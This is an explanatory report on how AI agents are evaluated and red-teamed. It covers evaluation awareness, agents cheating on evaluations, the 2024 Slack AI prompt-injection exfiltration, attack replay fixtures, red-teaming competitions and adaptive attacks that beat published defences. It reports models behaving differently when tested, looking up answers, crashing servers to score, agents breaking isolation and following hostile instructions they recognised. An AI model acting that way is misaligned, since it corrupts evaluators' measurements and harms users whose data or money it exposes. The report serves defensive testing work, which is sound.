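Evaluation awareness is an agent's ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers often measure it by showing a model transcripts of both and asking which is which. They usually report a score called AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

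In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues tested 12 models on a newer collection, and the scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The two studies' scores aren't directly comparable because the transcripts and questions differed. But within the 2026 study, the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

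Small differences between these published scores mean little, because the scores depend on details that have little to do with awareness. A set of questions that works well for one model may work badly for another, and Li and colleagues found that using a fixed set could lower a score by up to 0.08. Scores also depend on which model wrote the replies in the real conversations, since every judging model tended to find conversations with Claude more realistic than those with other models.

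Williams and colleagues found a much larger gap when they asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". According to OpenAI, replies that the model generated from copied conversations looked like tests only 5.1% of the time. This result is a strong argument for building tests from real use.

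Asking a model directly whether it is being tested may exaggerate how often it would notice unprompted. Counting mentions of testing in its written reasoning probably underestimates this, since a model may notice a test without writing about it. Li and colleagues cite tests by Apollo Research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could use this activity to separate test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each.

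Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which changing a model's internal signal for "this is a test" also changed its safety-related behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that such awareness has already influenced the results of tests for misaligned behaviour. It can make a model behave better because it is under observation, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

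An agent's ability to recognise a test is probably a more serious problem for a laboratory checking whether a model would deceive its users than for a shop checking whether an agent refunds the right amount. Recognising a test won't help an agent that can't apply the refund policy. But the agent might be more suspicious of a strange email if every customer in the database is called "Test User", and the shop would then overestimate its resistance to attack.

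Making tests more realistic helps, but not yet enough. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools while another model takes the test. Petri drafted several versions of each step, revised them using feedback from a copy of the tested model, and continued with the most realistic version. The tested model then compared each finished test with a real conversation and chose the more realistic one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the test half the time.

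Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the test in 26% of comparisons, up from 10%. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 2% to 7%, and GPT-5.5 from 1% to 6%. In a separate trial on coding tasks, the researchers ran the models inside software that programmers use, such as Claude Code. That raised the figure for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, but the other four models stayed at 3% or below.

The more realistic tests also led to different misbehaviour. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests that were part of routine work. The ordinary tests had stated the harm openly, and the model had refused. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less, partly because the realistic versions left out situations that had provoked drastic actions in the ordinary tests. A shop that tests with crude attacks could underestimate its agent's misbehaviour if the agent rejects an obvious demand for money but accepts one that looks like a normal request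 from the finance department.

### Agents that look up the answers

Some agents find the answers during a test. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that invalidates the measurement. It distinguishes finding information that gives away the solution from fooling the scoring system without doing the task. CAISI, where both researchers work, used language models to search its old transcripts for examples and had people check each reported success.

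The hacking answers that GPT-5 found online belong to the first kind. CAISI also found OpenAI's o3 looking up newer versions of the software it was meant to repair, where other programmers had already fixed the bug. It did this successfully in 2 of 498 tasks. Agents can also find answers without internet access. In one hacking exercise, they found the answer in a configuration file that CAISI had accidentally left accessible.

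Agents cheated successfully in 0.3% of runs on the hacking exercises and about the same share on SWE-bench Verified, but in 4.8% of runs on a private set of tasks about known software vulnerabilities. On those tasks, they could score by crashing a server with a flood of data instead of exploiting the intended flaw. CAISI treats these figures as lower bounds. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common.

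Cutting off the internet prevents some of this, but it can also make the test less realistic. Programmers look things up online, and an agent may need to download software to finish a task. CAISI decided to run its coding tests fully offline, but to allow software installation and access to a list of approved sites in its hacking tests. The shop could use a simpler rule, which is to give the agent the same internet access in the test as it will have after launch and keep the expected refunds out of anything it can reach.

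Newer models still try to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked for cheating attempted it. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI counts any action outside a task's rules as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Asking the models afterwards was an unreliable check, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Agents can also break the isolation that a test depends on. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation had found a way to communicate, although they were meant to be isolated from one another.

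### Lessons from malware analysis

Security researchers have dealt for decades with software that behaves differently under observation. Analysts run suspected malware in a sandbox to see what it does, so malware writers design programs to look for signs of a sandbox and act harmlessly if they find any. Aonzo and colleagues apply lessons from this work to agents, without claiming that agents are malware or even that they have stable goals. A system that can detect the conditions of a test may behave differently under them, whatever the cause.

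One recommendation is to run the same tasks in several versions of the test environment and report the worst result. A shop testing an agent that reads email, for example, could vary the response times, the logging and the software around the agent's tools while keeping the same hostile emails. A large difference between versions would show that the agent's behaviour depends on something that should be irrelevant. Reporting an average would hide this difference, and the live system might resemble the version with the worst result.

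The worst result can also be due to chance. Suppose an agent fails 5% of the time in every version, and the shop runs 40 cases in each of ten versions. There is a 39% chance that at least one version will show a failure rate of 12.5% or more. The shop should report the worst result, but retest that version on new cases before deciding that the environment caused the failures.

Aonzo and colleagues would also treat it as a warning sign if an agent probes its surroundings, for example by repeatedly checking the clock or the properties of the computer it runs on. This could produce false alarms for a coding agent, which has good reasons to inspect its computer. A refund agent has few such reasons, so the shop can realistically investigate every case.

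One recommendation is to repeat attack tests at unpredictable times after launch. A shop could mix a few invented complaints into its agent's live inbox, with accounts and order histories as complete as those of real customers. Surprise tests keep the team from preparing for them, for instance by re-enabling a slow filter the day before.

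## What does replaying known attacks prove?

Adversarial replay means running known attacks against the pipeline that will go live. Security teams do something similar with ordinary software, keeping a copy of each successful attack and trying it on every later version. Attacks on agents are harder to reuse because they may stop working for reasons unrelated to security. For instance, an attack written for a chat app may name a tool that the refund agent doesn't have. In the results, this would look the same as an attack that the agent resisted, so much of the work in a replay goes into making sure that each attack had a real chance of succeeding.

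### The steps of a replay

1. Collect attacks from incident reports, bug reports, public competitions and the logs of the company's own red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses).
2. Turn each attack into a test fixture, a repeatable test case that consists of starting data, a user task, the attack and a rule that says whether the attack worked. Invented marker data takes the place of any real secret.
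3. Adapt the attack to the pipeline, so that it refers to tools the agent has and arrives where an outsider could really insert text.
4. Run a positive control to confirm that the attack still works on a system known to be vulnerable.
5. Run the fixture several times on the release candidate, the version that the company intends to launch.
6. Score the state that each run leaves behind, such as payments and sent messages, rather than how sensible the agent's reply sounds.
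7. Keep the fixture and run it on every later version.

Public sources vary in how much detail they give testers. The OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises one attack in a few sentences. A tester could list the attack from that summary, but would need the report by PromptArmor, the security firm that found it, to rebuild it. PromptArmor now turns real attacks into invented test cases for its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*.

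### The Slack AI attack of 2024

Slack AI answers questions by searching a company's Slack messages and passing the results to a language model. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how one member of a workspace could use Slack AI to steal a secret from another. A developer had stored an API key, a kind of password for software, in a private channel. The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. When the developer asked Slack AI for the key, the search returned both messages, and the model followed the attacker's instruction. Its reply looked like an error message with a link for logging in again. The link's address contained the key, so clicking it would have sent the key to the attacker's website.

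Slack (2024) said it patched the problem on 20 August 2024 and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. A day earlier, it had told PromptArmor that the evidence was insufficient. According to Slack, the information in PromptArmor's first video came from a public channel, which every member of a workspace may read. A tester can prevent this kind of dispute by using a marker that exists in only one place and recording beforehand who may read it.

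The case also shows why a fixture should track the secret itself. In one of PromptArmor's demonstrations, Slack AI's answer cited only the developer's private channel as its source. In another, it cited the attacker's channel. A test that looked for the attacker's channel among the citations would have caught only the second attack. The fixture also shouldn't wait for somebody to click the link, because by then the model has already put the key into an address the attacker controls.

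On 14 August, Slack AI started searching uploaded files as well as messages. PromptArmor had finished testing by then, but thought it highly likely that a hostile document would work the same way as a hostile message. A test fixture that only posts messages wouldn't detect an attack through a document.

Kota recommends keeping a harmless version of the Slack attack as a permanent test. The tester puts a benign instruction in a public document and a marker in a private one, then asks a question likely to retrieve both documents. The test fails if the marker appears in an answer, a link or a tool call. Kota would rerun it after any change to the model, the search index, the access rules, the citation policy, or how the system takes in documents or displays replies.

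### A fixture for the refund agent

Suppose that the shop's staff can approve a large refund by writing a release code in the private notes on an order. Anyone who quotes the code on the phone can collect the money. The agent reads the notes when it looks up the order, but the code must never leave the order record. A fixture modelled on the Slack attack could look like this, using the fields that Kota suggests for a test record:

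| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Starting data | an invented customer, an order for a $30 kettle, and a release code in the private notes that releases no money |
| Who may see the code | the shop's staff, and the agent while it handles this order |
| Trigger | a complaint about a broken kettle, with a hidden paragraph that tries to make the agent put the code in a link |
| Expected behaviour | the agent refunds $30 to the original card and answers the customer, and the code stays in the order record |
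| Scoring rule | the attack has worked if the code appears in a reply, a link, a web request or the agent's memory |
| Severity | high, because a real code would release money |
| Versions | the configuration record of the tested pipeline |
| Owner | the engineer who has to fix a failure |
| Rerun after | any change to the model, instructions, email reader, order tool, filters or reply format |

The code should have the same format as real ones, since an obvious dummy could reveal the test. It must be unique so that a program can search everything the agent sent and be sure where a match came from. The program should also look for disguised versions, because an attacker can ask a model to spell the code backwards or split it across two links.

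Slack AI's search might not have returned the attacker's message, but the refund agent always reads the email. It also has to look up the order to do its job, so the attack and the secret both reach the model in every normal run. If a run ends before the agent opens the order, the testers should count it as incomplete rather than a pass.

The testers should also send the same complaint without the hidden paragraph. If the code appears in that reply, the agent leaks private notes even without an attacker. If the agent doesn't pay the $30, something is wrong with the agent or the test environment, and a failed attack would mean little.

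For the positive control, the shop could build a weakened copy of the agent, with the filters off and an extra instruction to follow any instructions in an email. If the copy leaks the code in 14 of 20 runs, the testers know that the hidden paragraph reaches the model, the notes are readable and the search program works. If it never leaks the code, they should look for a fault. They might find that the email reader deletes white text. That would protect the live pipeline if it uses the same reader, but the shop would have learned nothing about the model.

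To show that the attack is persuasive, the shop needs an ordinary agent that the attack has beaten before, because a copy that obeys everything would also obey an unpersuasive attack. One failed attempt on the ordinary agent doesn't prove that the fixture is broken, since successful attacks often fail when repeated. An attack that works half the time will fail five times in a row about 3% of the time.

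### Two competitions as sources of attacks

The largest public collections of attacks on agents come from competitions run by the security company Gray Swan, where people win money for making agents misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported on one held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported on a later one in March 2026.

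| | 2025 competition | Competition reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes as a share of attempts | about 3.4% | about 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In 2025, participants could type their attacks directly to the agent or hide them in material it read. Hidden attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct ones.

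All the attacks in the later competition were indirect prompt injections, and participants also had to keep the user from noticing. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker uses hostile text in a marketing email to try to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and against Gemini in all 37.

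Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of the successful attacks from 2025 for a benchmark called ART and ran them on 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attempts, the figure was close to 100% for most models.

The ART attack success rate of nearly 100% and the 2026 rates of 8.5% or less measure different things, so they don't show that agents became much safer between the two competitions. The ART figure is the share of scenarios in which at least one of several proven attacks worked, while the 2026 rates are shares of all attempts, including beginners' failed ones. The share of successful attempts was almost the same in both competitions, but their rules and models differed too much for this to show that nothing changed.

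The 2026 rates also don't estimate a shop's risk. Participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action they had to cause, information real attackers rarely have. Gray Swan also asked vendors to turn off their filters. An attack that beat a model under these conditions might fail against a full pipeline, so the shop has to test the attack to find out.

The attacks are hard to obtain. Zou and colleagues planned to keep ART on a private leaderboard. Each laboratory received the later competition's attacks on its own models and on models with published weights. The UK and US government institutes received everything, and the public received the test software and 95 attacks.

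### How the choice of attacks decides the result

Dziemian and colleagues chose 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and tried them on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten a robust model usually worked on weaker ones. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

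Zou and colleagues had found the same one-way transfer in 2025, and also that models from one developer tend to share weaknesses. CAISI, a partner in the later study, also points out the one-way transfer in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a general weakness in how models follow instructions to get past strong safety training, while simpler tricks are enough for a weak model. Some of the transfer may instead have occurred because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on the next.

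Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much a score depends on the attacks:

| Attacks used | Success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Attacks in the selected set that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% |
| All attempts in the competition reported in 2026 | 0.5% |
| All 2,679 selected attacks | 2.5% |
| "Very strong" attacks in another Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 4.7% |
| The same benchmark, 100 attempts | 63% |

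The last two figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. That benchmark may have differed from the competition in more than its attacks. But the first three figures come from one study, and a company could truthfully report any of them as its model's resistance to known attacks.

The 2.5% success rate, about 67 successes, also depends heavily on a few attacks. At least half of the 44 attacks that came from Opus itself worked again when the researchers repeated them. Those 44 attacks made up under 2% of the set but produced roughly a third or more of the successes.

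The 95 public attacks are an extreme case because all of them had beaten Qwen and none had transferred to a closed model (one whose developer doesn't publish its weights). Choosing them this way was probably a sensible way to publish examples without helping criminals. If the shop rents a closed model and replays the 95 attacks, it should expect a pass however vulnerable the model is, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is close to 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted all 95, even though participants beat it in every scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 also resisted all 95.

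The 95 attacks are still useful for checking that the test setup works, with Qwen as the positive control. They would also be a more serious test for a shop whose agent runs on Qwen or a similar open model.

### What a clean replay supports

If none of the attacks works, the shop can say only that these attacks, as worded, no longer work on this version of the pipeline when inserted where the testers put them. The result doesn't cover attacks the shop didn't collect, or the same ideas in other words or in German. Sakib and colleagues showed how much moving identical text into a tool description can change the result. A clean replay also can't show what an attacker could achieve by revising an attack after each failure.

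"No longer" also needs support, because it implies that the attacks used to work on this agent, or at least on something like it. If the shop skips the positive control, it can only say that it sent some text to the agent and nothing bad happened.

The shop should record what stopped each attack. Suppose it replays 200 attacks and a filter removes 180 of them before the model reads them. Only the other 20 test the model, so the shop has little idea what would happen if the filter failed or somebody switched it off. It can find out by replaying the 180 attacks in a sandbox without the filter.

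If an attack does work, even once, it exposes a weakness that takes no special skill to exploit, because the method is already public.

Replay is also good at detecting old faults that return. The shop might stop an attack in March by changing the agent's instructions, then lose the protection in June when an engineer shortens those instructions. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming* advises companies to run automated security scans on every deployment and on a schedule. The scheduled runs can catch changes that the provider makes to a rented model.

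Laboratories sometimes publish results on known attacks with little detail. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 safety document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for prompt injection, from an internal test of known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. To interpret such a score, a customer would need to know when the testers collected the attacks, which models the attacks had succeeded against and whether they still work on any model.

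### Stale attacks

Known attacks become less effective as developers train newer models to resist them. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) ran 40 cases from AgentDojo's office workspace on GPT-5.6-Luna. None of the attacks worked, even with no added defence, so the cases couldn't show which of four defences was best.

A model can also look better than an older one because nobody has yet designed attacks for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on an updated set of 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they transferred well between models. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15, compared with 0.4% and 4.8% against the earlier Claude Opus 5.

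Anthropic points out that models attacked in the competitions usually score worse on this benchmark, because participants tailored their attacks to those models. It therefore reports results only for models that weren't in the competitions. This makes the comparison between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 fairer, but both scores measure resistance to attacks that people developed on other models, and an attacker who spent a week on Fable 5.1 might do better.

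A new model can still be vulnerable to old attacks. When Zou and colleagues ran ART on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which hadn't been in the 2025 competition, the attacks worked on them too. The shop can't assume an old attack is harmless without trying it.

Replaying old attacks costs little and can reveal faults that have returned, so the shop has no reason to delete them. But it should report their results separately from those of recent attacks. It also helps to report the share of the collection that still works against at least one current model. If only 10 of 500 attacks do, a clean replay of all 500 is hardly better evidence than a clean replay of those 10.

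New competitions provide fresh attacks. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported in October that the relaunched contest focuses on agents and offers $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 competitions as sources for the company's tests. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private to keep them out of training data, because a model could otherwise learn to resist those texts without getting better at resisting new ones.

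### Gaps in a large collection

A collection of thousands of attacks may contain only a few ideas. Zorz (2026) described this problem in November in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates before they counted successes, but their method detects only exact copies, so changing one character makes an attack count as new. They later found 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one participant, that presented the situation to the model as a simulation with a control panel. These attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models, so a shop would want the idea in its collection, but it doesn't need all 63 versions.

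Chang and colleagues propose nine questions for checking what a collection covers:

- Does the pipeline treat the source of the text as trusted?
- Does the attack arrive in one piece or in several?
- Can the user see it?
- Could a person understand it without decoding or translating it?
- Does it take effect only under some condition?
- Does it try to change what the agent remembers?
- Is it about the same subject as the user's task?
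- Does it change which actions the agent takes, or only their contents?
- Does it let the agent finish the user's task?

Each question has two possible answers, so each pair of questions has four combinations of answers. The nine questions form 36 pairs, which makes 144 combinations. The researchers examined nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo and the one from the later Gray Swan competition, and found that 19 of the 144 combinations appeared in none of them. Among pairs of the less common properties, such as hidden text or attacks on memory, 15 of 36 combinations were missing. Even a large benchmark can lack variety. One of the nine has 208,095 different attacks but only four attack scenarios.

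To test whether such gaps matter, Chang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the attacks in the 40 AgentDojo cases that GPT-5.6-Luna had resisted. Each new attack took effect only if a condition was met, related to the user's own task, and changed the content of an action rather than adding a new action. Seven of the 40 new attacks (17.5%) worked.

For the refund agent, an ordinary attack might try to get an extra $40 sent to an outside account. An attack like the rewritten ones would try to change the card number just as the agent was about to pay a genuine refund. A check that counts payments would catch the extra payment but miss the changed card number.

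Forty cases on one model are too few for a precise rate. The researchers also chose GPT-5.6-Luna partly because it did so well on the original cases, so the contrast is larger than it would be for a typical model. But a team that has just had a clean replay also has a system that passes the known cases, and it doesn't know how that system would handle slightly different ones.

Collections also differ in how people produce the attacks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 papers on prompt injection. Of the 37 about attacks, 14 used software to search for effective wording. Defences and benchmarks still relied mainly on hand-written templates, which, according to the review, creates a "false sense of security".

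The shop can check its coverage with a grid. The rows would be the places where outside text enters (emails, attached files and the delivery company's tool description), and the columns would be the things an attacker might want (money, customer data or a lasting change to the agent's memory). If 500 attacks all fall into the square for emails and money, the other eight squares are untested.

### Fixes that fit only the replay set

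When a replay finds a weakness, engineers fix it and run the replay again. Giskard's *From Red-Team Finding to Regression Test*, a tutorial from a company that sells testing software, teaches this routine using a deliberately weak support bot. The user scans the bot for weaknesses, saves the attacks, strengthens the bot, replays the attacks and keeps one as a permanent test. Replaying the saved attacks after a fix shows whether the fix stops them, but not whether it is general or only recognises their wording.

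In the release-code fixture, for example, an engineer could add a filter that deletes any link next to the words "log in again". The replay would then show no successful attacks, but an attacker could get around the filter by writing "confirm your address" instead. This is overfitting, where a system adjusts to the cases in a test and improves much less on others.

The remedy is to hold back some variants of each attack. Before the engineers see anything, someone outside the team writes several versions of each attack, varying the wording, language, entry point or goal. The engineers receive some and the tester keeps the rest. Suppose the weak copy of the agent falls for 60% of both groups. If the fixed agent falls for none of the engineers' versions but 35% of the held-back ones, the fix mostly works by matching wording. If it falls for almost none of either, the fix probably works against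 that kind of attack.

If the variants are too similar, the held-back test is too easy. If the shop split Gray Swan's group of 63 near-copies at random, almost identical texts would be in both halves, and even a filter for one phrase would do well on the held-back half. The tester should therefore also hold back some whole groups of related attacks.

Writing variants can take little work. The language model that Chang and colleagues used produced an acceptable version of 35 of the 40 cases on its first try and the other five within three tries. The shop should still run a positive control on each variant, because a rewritten attack may no longer work.

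Held-back variants are especially important if the shop or its supplier trains a model on known attacks. Zorz reported a case in which training on more prompt injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A replay of the training examples could easily miss that.

A fix can also pass every variant by making the agent useless. In the experiment with the rewritten AgentDojo cases, two of the defences each reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. While under attack, the agent completed only 40% of its users' tasks with a small model that classified text as safe or hostile, but 90% with a language model that removed injected instructions. The shop should therefore run a set of ordinary complaints alongside every replay.

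## How should testing allow for attackers who adapt?

An attacker whose email fails to fool the shop's agent can write a better one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker makes an attempt, scores how close it came to the goal, revises it based on how the system behaved, and tries again. Replaying known attacks covers only the first round of this loop.

Even a failed attempt can help the attacker. Suppose a hostile email gets the shop's model to request a payment to an outside account, but a filter blocks the payment. A tester who can read the logs learns that the model is vulnerable and that only the filter stopped the payment. A real attacker might see only a polite reply and would need more attempts to learn the same thing.

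*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to run the loop. People can write and revise attacks by hand. A search program can keep a pool of attacks, have a language model produce variations and retain the best. Reinforcement learning can train the attacking model to propose better attacks. Gradient-based methods use the target model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to the text would push the model towards the attacker's goal. The researchers consider gradient-based methods unreliable against language models and generally recommend the other three, which don't need access to the model's internals.

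### Why a low score on fixed attacks can mislead

A company that tries ten defences on the same 500 attacks and buys the one with the lowest attack success rate has found the defence that works best against those 500 attacks. That isn't enough, because criminals have every reason to replace emails that stop working.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a defence should check whether the agent's next action serves the user's request. For example, paying a stranger $40 doesn't help a customer with a broken kettle, whatever reason the email gives. Most defences try to decide whether a piece of text looks like a known attack or affects the model like one. The paper traces their weakness to this approach, because the attacker controls the text and can often make the same demand in a form the defence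 doesn't recognise.

One study tested seven existing defences on AgentDojo with two small open models, and compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On one model, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the adaptive attacks 41.8%. On the other, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some defences where fixed attacks rarely succeeded.

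These figures probably overstate the effect of adapting. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks, which cost more to run, ran on only 40 cases that the researchers had selected as vulnerable. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would have shown how much of the rise came from the selection. He and colleagues also built a defence that kept the success rate of every adaptive attack they tried below 10%. Since the same team built the defence and ran the attacks, an outside team should try to break it too.

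### Twelve defences against stronger attacks

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. For most of the defences, the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12.

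| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting (3 defences) | adds wording that, for example, marks outside text or repeats the user's request | above 95% against all three |
| Training (3) | trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering (4) | uses a separate model to classify text as safe or unsafe | above 90% against three, 71% against the other |
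| Secret knowledge (2) | runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | 95% against one; the other failed in every case |

On AgentDojo, adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. Two of the prompting defences had attack success rates as low as 1% against AgentDojo's own fixed attacks. For MetaSecAlign, one of the trained models, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

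Keeping the check secret helped only a little. MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, runs the agent a second time without the user's real request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. Attacks beat it 95% of the time when the attacking program knew the design, and 76% of the time when it had no information about the check.

The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario. On a smaller set of scenarios that allowed a direct comparison, the search program succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively in 100%. People may therefore succeed even when an automated attacker finds nothing. The comparison doesn't show that a typical person would do better than the program, because the participants' figure combines the efforts of hundreds of people.

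The study shows that the 12 defences can be beaten, but not how much effort this takes in practice. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best, and they deliberately set no limit on computing power. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. They still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because filters block unsophisticated attacks. None of the 12 defences works by withholding permissions from the agent, a different kind of protection.

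### Attacks that carry over to new tasks

An attacker can do some of the revising without using the shop's live agent. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute demonstrated this with the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent described earlier. They developed new attacks using a random selection of user tasks from AgentDojo's office workspace, then measured success on other tasks from that workspace. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

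The testers can't simply have tuned their wording to the second group of tasks, because those tasks were new. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's bank, travel and Slack settings. The model dates from October 2024, so the 81% can't be used to estimate the risk from current models, but testers can use the same method on any model.

For the shop, the experiment means that limiting how many emails each sender can submit is weak protection. An attacker could rent the same model, build an imitation refund agent and spend a week testing and improving an email on that copy before sending the shop anything.

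### Revising attacks found on real websites

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested web-browsing agents against attacks that were revised after each failure. Most of the starting attacks had appeared on live websites. When an attack failed, one language model analyzed the record of the run for the cause, and others rewrote the attack. They could change its wording, formatting or position on the page, but not the user's task. An attack counted as successful if it met a criterion set before the first attempt. Each search ended at the first success or after 64 attempts.

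The researchers used this method, called BrowseSafe-Adapt, to test seven models on 1,024 tasks each. The last two columns separate attacks that only had to change the agent's answer from those that had to change something in an application, such as a file or a message.

| Model | Original attack | Up to 64 attempts, with revisions | Goal: change the answer | Goal: change an application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
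| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 93% | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 94% | 98% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95% | 97% | 90% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95% | 97% | 91% |

Part of the rise could come from repetition, because the original attack got one attempt and the search got up to 64. By a rough calculation, if every task were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, sending the original attack 64 times would succeed against GPT-5.5 in about 27% of tasks. Those assumptions are the most favourable to repetition, and 27% is still far below the search's 65%, so the revisions must have helped. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives 73%, which is more than the search achieved, so repetition alone might explain its result. Testers can find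 out by giving the unrevised attack the same number of attempts.

The attacking models had two advantages that a stranger emailing the shop would lack: a detailed record of each failed run to learn from, and a test environment that the researchers reset before every attempt. An attacker with an imitation agent would also have both advantages.

Chen and colleagues also found that models can recognise an attack and still follow it. They asked models to label pages as safe or hostile, and separately had them carry out tasks on the same pages. In about 74% of the cases where a model followed a hostile instruction, it had also labelled the page as hostile. So even if a model can identify an email as hostile, a shop shouldn't assume that an agent built on that model will resist it.

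### Attackers who change their goal

An attacker can also adapt by changing the attack's goal. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks whose intended result looks much like a correct answer. In its example, a user asks for an announcement of a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. An attack that makes the assistant abandon the announcement is easy to recognise as a departure from the task, but one that changes the starting time to 11 a.m. leaves everything else intact.

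They compared such "near-target" attacks with ordinary ones on seven models, with three attempts per case, and didn't count errors that a model also made without an attack. On language tasks such as answering questions and summarising, near-target attacks that aimed for a wrong answer succeeded more often than ordinary ones against every model, by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points. Against a large version of MetaSecAlign, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 3.2% with ordinary attacks to 36.7% with these. It was 18.4% when the near-target attacks aimed for a harmful result, such as revealing a private phone number.

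Gong and colleagues wrote all the attacks in advance and used the same ones on every model, so an attacker who revised them might do better. Some of the new goals were less serious than stealing money. Still, the results show testers can try thousands of wordings and miss a weakness because every wording asks for the same thing. An email might ask the refund agent to send $40 instead of $30 to the customer's own card. A test that looks only for payments to strangers would record that attack as a failure even if the agent paid the $40.

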